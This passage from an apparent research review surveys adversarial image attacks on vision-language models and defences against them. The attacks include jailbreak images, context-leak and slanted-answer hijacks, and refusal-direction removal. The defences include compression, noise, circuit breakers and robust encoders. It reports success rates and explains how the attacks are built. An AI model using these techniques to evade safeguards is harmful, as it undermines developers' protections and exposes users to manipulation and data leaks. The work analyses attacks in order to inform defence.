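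The improvement on commercial models was small. Lin and colleagues tried up to 100 different images per request and counted a success if any of them worked. Depending on the set of requests, the attack succeeded 1–5% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4, 6–19% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1–3% on GPT-5. With one image per request, the rates were 0%, 3% and 2%, respectively. They report an average improvement of 70% over ordinary images on these models, but the ordinary images often succeeded only 1% of the time.

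Their results on open adapter models look much stronger, and at first seem to contradict Schaeffer and colleagues. Even ordinary images built on LLaVA-1.5 succeeded about half the time on three other adapter models, partly because they had 100 attempts and partly because some of these models often comply with harmful requests anyway. On the AdvBench requests, for example, ordinary images reached 35% on LLaVA-1.6, but Cui and colleagues measured 21% on the same model with no attack.

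Lin and colleagues had far less success against Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision, and concluded that images transfer poorly from adapter models to early-fusion models. But both targets have a separate vision encoder, unlike the early-fusion model that Rando and colleagues attacked, so the comparison is weak evidence about early fusion itself.

The newest models in these two jailbreak studies date from 2025, but Shahgir and colleagues' misperception images worked on models about a year newer. More advanced test models therefore can't explain why the jailbreak images did worse.

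## What image input adds to the risk, and how defences have fared

Hijack images rarely work on models they weren't made for, so they mainly threaten models whose weights the attacker has. But an attacker with the weights can also attack through text, so image input adds to the risk only if images give the attacker something that text does not.

The argument that image input adds to the risk is that pixels can be adjusted gradually. An attacker with access to a model's gradients can improve an image in small steps, while a text attack has to swap whole tokens and test the results. The gradual search should succeed more often or take less computation, so accepting images would make a language model easier to attack.

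The premise about pixels holds for adapter models such as LLaVA. The claim about how often attacks succeed and how much effort they take has to be tested by experiment. The conclusion also depends on the attacker's goal, because an easier attack through images matters less if text can already achieve that goal.

### The 2023 comparison with text

Bailey and colleagues compared their images with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the nonsense-string attack that had inspired their ensemble test. They allowed GCG 32 tokens, the number they said LLaVA uses for one image.

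| Attack | Text (GCG) | Image at ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific string | 13.5% | 99% |
| Context leak | 0% | 73% |
| Jailbreak | 82% | 92% |

For jailbreaks, the gap between image and text attacks is small and depends on the perturbation budget. The text attack did better than both images limited to 4/255 and images with no limit.

The gap is much larger when the attacker needs exact control, but part of it comes from the scoring. In the specific-string test, most answers under the text attack contained the attacker's sentence but counted as failures because stray tokens followed it. Bailey and colleagues required an exact match because a garbled web address is useless and odd text may alert the user. Still, a correct address followed by junk would fool some people, so 13.5% probably understates what the text attack could do. The context-leak result is more solid, because the text attack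 often produced pieces of the email command but failed to fill in the user's own words.

The success rates also don't measure how noticeable the attacks are. A user is more likely to pass an assistant an image altered at 8/255 than a nonsense string, because the image still resembles the original and the string is conspicuous. However, Bailey and colleagues tried only one text attack method and acknowledged that future ones might do much better.

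### Early-fusion models

Early-fusion models break the smooth path from pixel to output. Chameleon, the open model family that Rando and colleagues attacked, turns each image into 1,024 tokens from a fixed list. A tiny change to a pixel either leaves a token unchanged or swaps it for another, much as in text. If the argument about smooth search is right, images should lose their advantage for attackers in these models.

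Rando and colleagues made the conversion differentiable by approximating it during the search. They built a separate image for each of 80 harmful requests and succeeded on 71.3%, compared with 63.8% for GCG and 2.5% with no attack. They estimated that the image search needed about a third as much compute as GCG, although they had not tuned either method for efficiency.

This result supports the argument less than it seems to. The image attack's lead was six requests out of 80, and the researchers measured it with the approximation in place of Chameleon's real image conversion. When the same images went through the real conversion, as they would in ordinary use, their success rate fell to 47.5%, below that of the text attack. The success rate of a second version of the image attack fell from 70.0% to 0%.

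An attacker who has the weights can also interfere with the model directly instead of crafting an input. Rando and colleagues tested a method that finds the direction in a model's internal states associated with refusal and removes it while the model runs. Using 20 example requests, the method succeeded on 81.3% of new ones, compared with 72.5% for the best single image and 46.3% for GCG. Someone who wants to jailbreak their own copy of a model therefore has little need for an image. Images matter more when the victim runs the model, as in the assistant scenario, because the attacker can supply a picture but can't edit the model.

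The images also did not help against other models. The best text string raised the success rate on LLaVA-1.6 from 8.8% with no attack to 41.3%, while the images reached only 10.0%. This agrees with Gupta and colleagues' finding that text jailbreaks transfer between VLMs better than images do. However, text strings transferred inconsistently, and one optimized on more requests scored 7.5%, slightly below the rate with no attack.

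Images did have an advantage in avoiding detection. Some filters reject prompts with high perplexity, meaning that the model assigns the wording a low probability. GCG's nonsense text raised perplexity, but prompts had slightly lower perplexity with the adversarial images than with ordinary ones.

Adding image input may also weaken a model's safety without any attack. LLaVA complied with four of 100 harmful requests when shown an ordinary picture of the Eiffel Tower, and Bailey and colleagues suspected that turning LLaMA-2 into a VLM had undone some of its safety training. This is thin evidence, and they reported no score for LLaMA-2 alone. Their suspicion is still plausible, because Wang and colleagues' VLM often stopped refusing after further training on general-purpose data.

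### Images that slant the answer

In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed a hijack that is less obvious to the user than one that makes a model answer every question with the same advertisement. The model still answers the user's question about the picture, but with a slant the attacker chose. Asked about a chart of a share price, for example, it describes the chart but makes the investment sound good or bad. They presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025.

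Prompt Matching copies a model's own response to a written instruction, so it works only as well as the model follows that instruction. Zhang and colleagues instead had ChatGPT write the slanted answers and searched for an image that made the VLM give similar ones. Their method fits the 2023 definition of Behaviour Matching, with a stronger model supplying the target answers. They present it as a departure from Behaviour Matching, which they describe as producing fixed text regardless of the question, but they overlook the context leak, where the right output depends on what the user typed.

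They tested twelve goals on three open VLMs, changing each pixel value by at most 32/255. The table shows how often LLaVA's answers met some of these goals. The middle column gives the results when the model received an unaltered picture and a written instruction.

| Goal | No attack | Written instruction | Altered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 13% | 68% | 41% |
| Negative tone | 3% | 25% | 5% |
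| Answer in Spanish | 0% | 1% | 21% |
| Republican slant | 0% | 27% | 18% |
| Advertisement | 0% | 9% | 33% |
| Malicious link | 0% | 9% | 25% |

Zhang and colleagues describe all twelve as comparable to written instructions, which somewhat overstates the result for negative tone. More surprisingly, some images worked where the instruction hardly did. The researchers suggest that training LLaVA to describe images had suppressed abilities its language model still had, and that the altered images restored them. If so, images may have less of an advantage over text in newer VLMs that follow instructions well.

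The slanted answers were also believable. ChatGPT rated about 96% of them relevant to both the question and the picture, compared with none of the answers from a jailbreak image. A user would therefore have less reason to notice this attack than the fixed sentence of 2023. But making the change to the picture harder to see weakened the effect. On MiniGPT-4, halving the perturbation budget reduced positive answers from 44% to 26%.

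Images made using MiniGPT-4 also shifted the tone of other open vision-language models. On LLaVA, positive answers rose from 13% to 47%. But the researchers tried ten versions of each image and reported the most successful, and changing a model's tone is much easier than making it produce an exact sentence. On GPT-4o, positive answers fell from 28% to 23%, and the share of negative answers barely changed.

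### Compression and noise

If a hijack depends on faint patterns in the pixels, blurring those patterns might stop it. One commenter on the 2023 forum post proposed severely compressing every picture before it reaches the model. Lossy compression discards detail that people don't notice, which is where an attacker hides the changes. Supporters thought this would do little harm because a chatbot rarely needs fine detail. Someone offered to bet about $2,000 that a mixture of compression methods and models could stay above 50% accuracy after another year of attacks.

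Someone replied that researchers had tried this on image classifiers. One defence that included JPEG compression had claimed 60% accuracy under attack, but a later team reduced that to 0% by designing the attack around the defence. They wanted certified robustness instead, a proof that no change below a given size can alter the result. One of the authors predicted that compression might stop images with small changes spread over the whole picture, but might not stop the moving patches, which work anywhere in the picture and contain larger features.

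The tests in the published paper support the second half of that prediction. Bailey and colleagues added random noise to specific-string images or compressed them as JPEGs, and the moving patches survived high levels of both. Some of these patches had developed recognisable shapes, such as text and objects, which compression is meant to preserve. Among the other images, those with larger perturbation budgets withstood noise better. The team had not designed any of the images to resist either defence.

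Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with their own images on MiniGPT-4. JPEG compression cut positive answers from 44% to 23%, close to the 18% for unaltered pictures. With a moving patch, compression barely changed the rate, which went from 54% to 52%. Regenerating the picture with a diffusion model worked better, lowering the patch's rate to 25%. Their results for random noise are unclear, because they describe it as effective but list a higher success rate with noise than without.

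Compression can still help if it forces an attacker to use a moving patch that covers half the picture, as in 2023. A person would notice such a patch, but an assistant browsing alone might not report it.

The argument for using noise as a defence has since become stronger. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked LLaVA with images designed to spoil its captions and answers. Adding random noise to the images before the model saw them restored much of its performance, with little loss on ordinary images. This worked even when the attacker prepared for the noise by averaging over many noisy copies. The noise moved the model's encoding of an attacked image back toward that of the original, raising their cosine similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. However, the researchers say noise does not protect against an attacker who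 has full knowledge of the defence and adapts to it, which was the objection in 2023.

### Circuit breakers

Another approach is to accept that some attacks will get in and to stop the model from completing a harmful answer. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this by changing the model's internal states. Andy Zou, the first author, had also led the work on GCG.

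The training uses harmful text, $x_s$, and ordinary text, $x_r$. Write $h_0(x)$ for the original model's internal state on a text and $h(x)$ for the state of the model in training. The training minimises

$$c_s \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_0(x_s), h(x_s))\big) + c_r \lVert h_0(x_r) - h(x_r) \rVert$$

where $c_s$ and $c_r$ set the weight of each part. The first part pushes the states behind harmful text away from their original direction until the two are at right angles. The second keeps the states for ordinary text where they were. If an attack later gets the model to begin a harmful answer, its states are no longer the ones that would let it continue, and it tends to break off or produce nonsense. The defence doesn't need to recognise the attack, so in principle it should work equally well against text and images.

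In their abstract, Zou and colleagues borrow a word from the 2023 paper, stating that circuit breakers let a VLM "reliably withstand image 'hijacks' that aim to produce harmful content". To test this, they attacked a newer version of LLaVA on 133 harmful requests, with changes to each pixel value limited to 32/255. Circuit breakers cut the share of requests the model complied with by 84%, while its scores on two general tests stayed within 0.5% of the original. An instruction telling the model to avoid harmful answers gave almost no protection.

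Rando and colleagues then applied circuit breakers to Chameleon, training only on text. The success rates of their two image attacks fell from 71.3% to 0% and from 70.0% to 3.8%, and GCG's fell from 63.8% to 10.0%. The low rates for images are more impressive because they kept the smooth approximation, which favours the attacker. But they found that the training often made models unusable, with answers full of stray symbols, and they did not report how well the protected Chameleon handled ordinary tasks.

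Both groups ran their image attacks directly against the protected models, but with the usual aim of making the model begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. Neither designed an image attack to get around the diversion. Attacks tailored in that way had defeated the compression defence for classifiers, so these low rates are not an upper limit on attackers' success.

A more basic limit is that circuit breakers respond to harmful content, and most hijacks don't produce anything harmful in itself. A model might properly write a link to a website, an email containing the user's own words or a false statement about the Eiffel Tower in another context. Only the attacker's purpose makes them harmful, and the words alone don't reveal it. Zou and colleagues similarly limit their claim to content that a model should never produce. Of the four attacks in the 2023 paper, only the jailbreak clearly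 produces such content.

Circuit breakers sharply reduced harmful actions in tests on AI agents, but in those tests the user had asked for something harmful, such as fraud. In the context leak attack, the user's request is innocent and the action is an ordinary email. A developer could add examples of leaked data to the training, but the model would have to distinguish leaks from emails the user wants to send.

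### More robust vision encoders

A defence inside the vision encoder could also cover hijacks that produce harmless-looking output, because it acts before the model generates text. The usual method is adversarial training, which trains the encoder on attacked images so that small changes to an image have little effect on the encoder's output.

This makes the encoder less accurate on ordinary images. In *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, a survey by Fu and Zhang (2026), standard CLIP averages about 60% accuracy on nine sets of ordinary images and 2% when an attacker may change each pixel value by 1/255. An adversarially trained version called FARE averages 47% and 18%, and another, TeCoA, 34% and 21%. Some methods that leave the encoder unchanged and clean up its input or output do much better in the same table, and the best, COLA, averages 62% and 46%. But Fu and Zhang describe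 only a standard attack and don't indicate that it took the clean-up into account, so these figures are open to the same objection as the compression proposal.

FARE keeps its output close to CLIP's so that developers can put it into an existing VLM without retraining the rest. Malik and colleagues argue that this limits how robust FARE can become. They took an encoder that had been adversarially trained from the start on a very large collection of images and captions, and trained a new LLaVA around it. In another version, they also trained the adapter and language model on attacked images.

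The table gives average results on ordinary images and under their strongest attack at 8/255. The caption score measures agreement with human-written captions, and higher is better.

| Vision encoder | Captions, ordinary | Captions, attacked | Questions, ordinary | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| New encoder | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
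| New encoder, with further adversarial training | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

The new encoder is better than FARE in every column, so the older trade-off was partly a result of the method. But an attack still cuts the best version's caption score by more than half and its accuracy by about two-fifths. The initial encoder also matters. When Malik and colleagues gave the same further training to a LLaVA with standard CLIP, its caption score on ordinary images fell to 54.8, and it still scored zero under attack.

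Their test closest to an image hijack tried to force a particular caption. The attack succeeded almost every time against standard CLIP and usually succeeded against FARE at 8/255, but the new models largely resisted it. They also produced much less toxic text under jailbreak images, without being trained to do so. These results are encouraging for defence against hijacks that use small pixel changes, which are harder to make because they must work across many user requests. They are little evidence about patches, which can change part of a picture without limit.

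Making an encoder more robust to faint patterns can also make it less robust to visible ones. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested encoders on objects with misleading labels, such as a cat with the word "dog" on it, and on unaltered photographs that classifiers find difficult. FARE and TeCoA encoders did worse than standard CLIP on both, with average accuracies of about 32% and 34%. Attacks such as FigStep already exploit readable text in pictures. Jia and colleagues did not test the newer encoder that Malik and colleagues used, which may not share this weakness.
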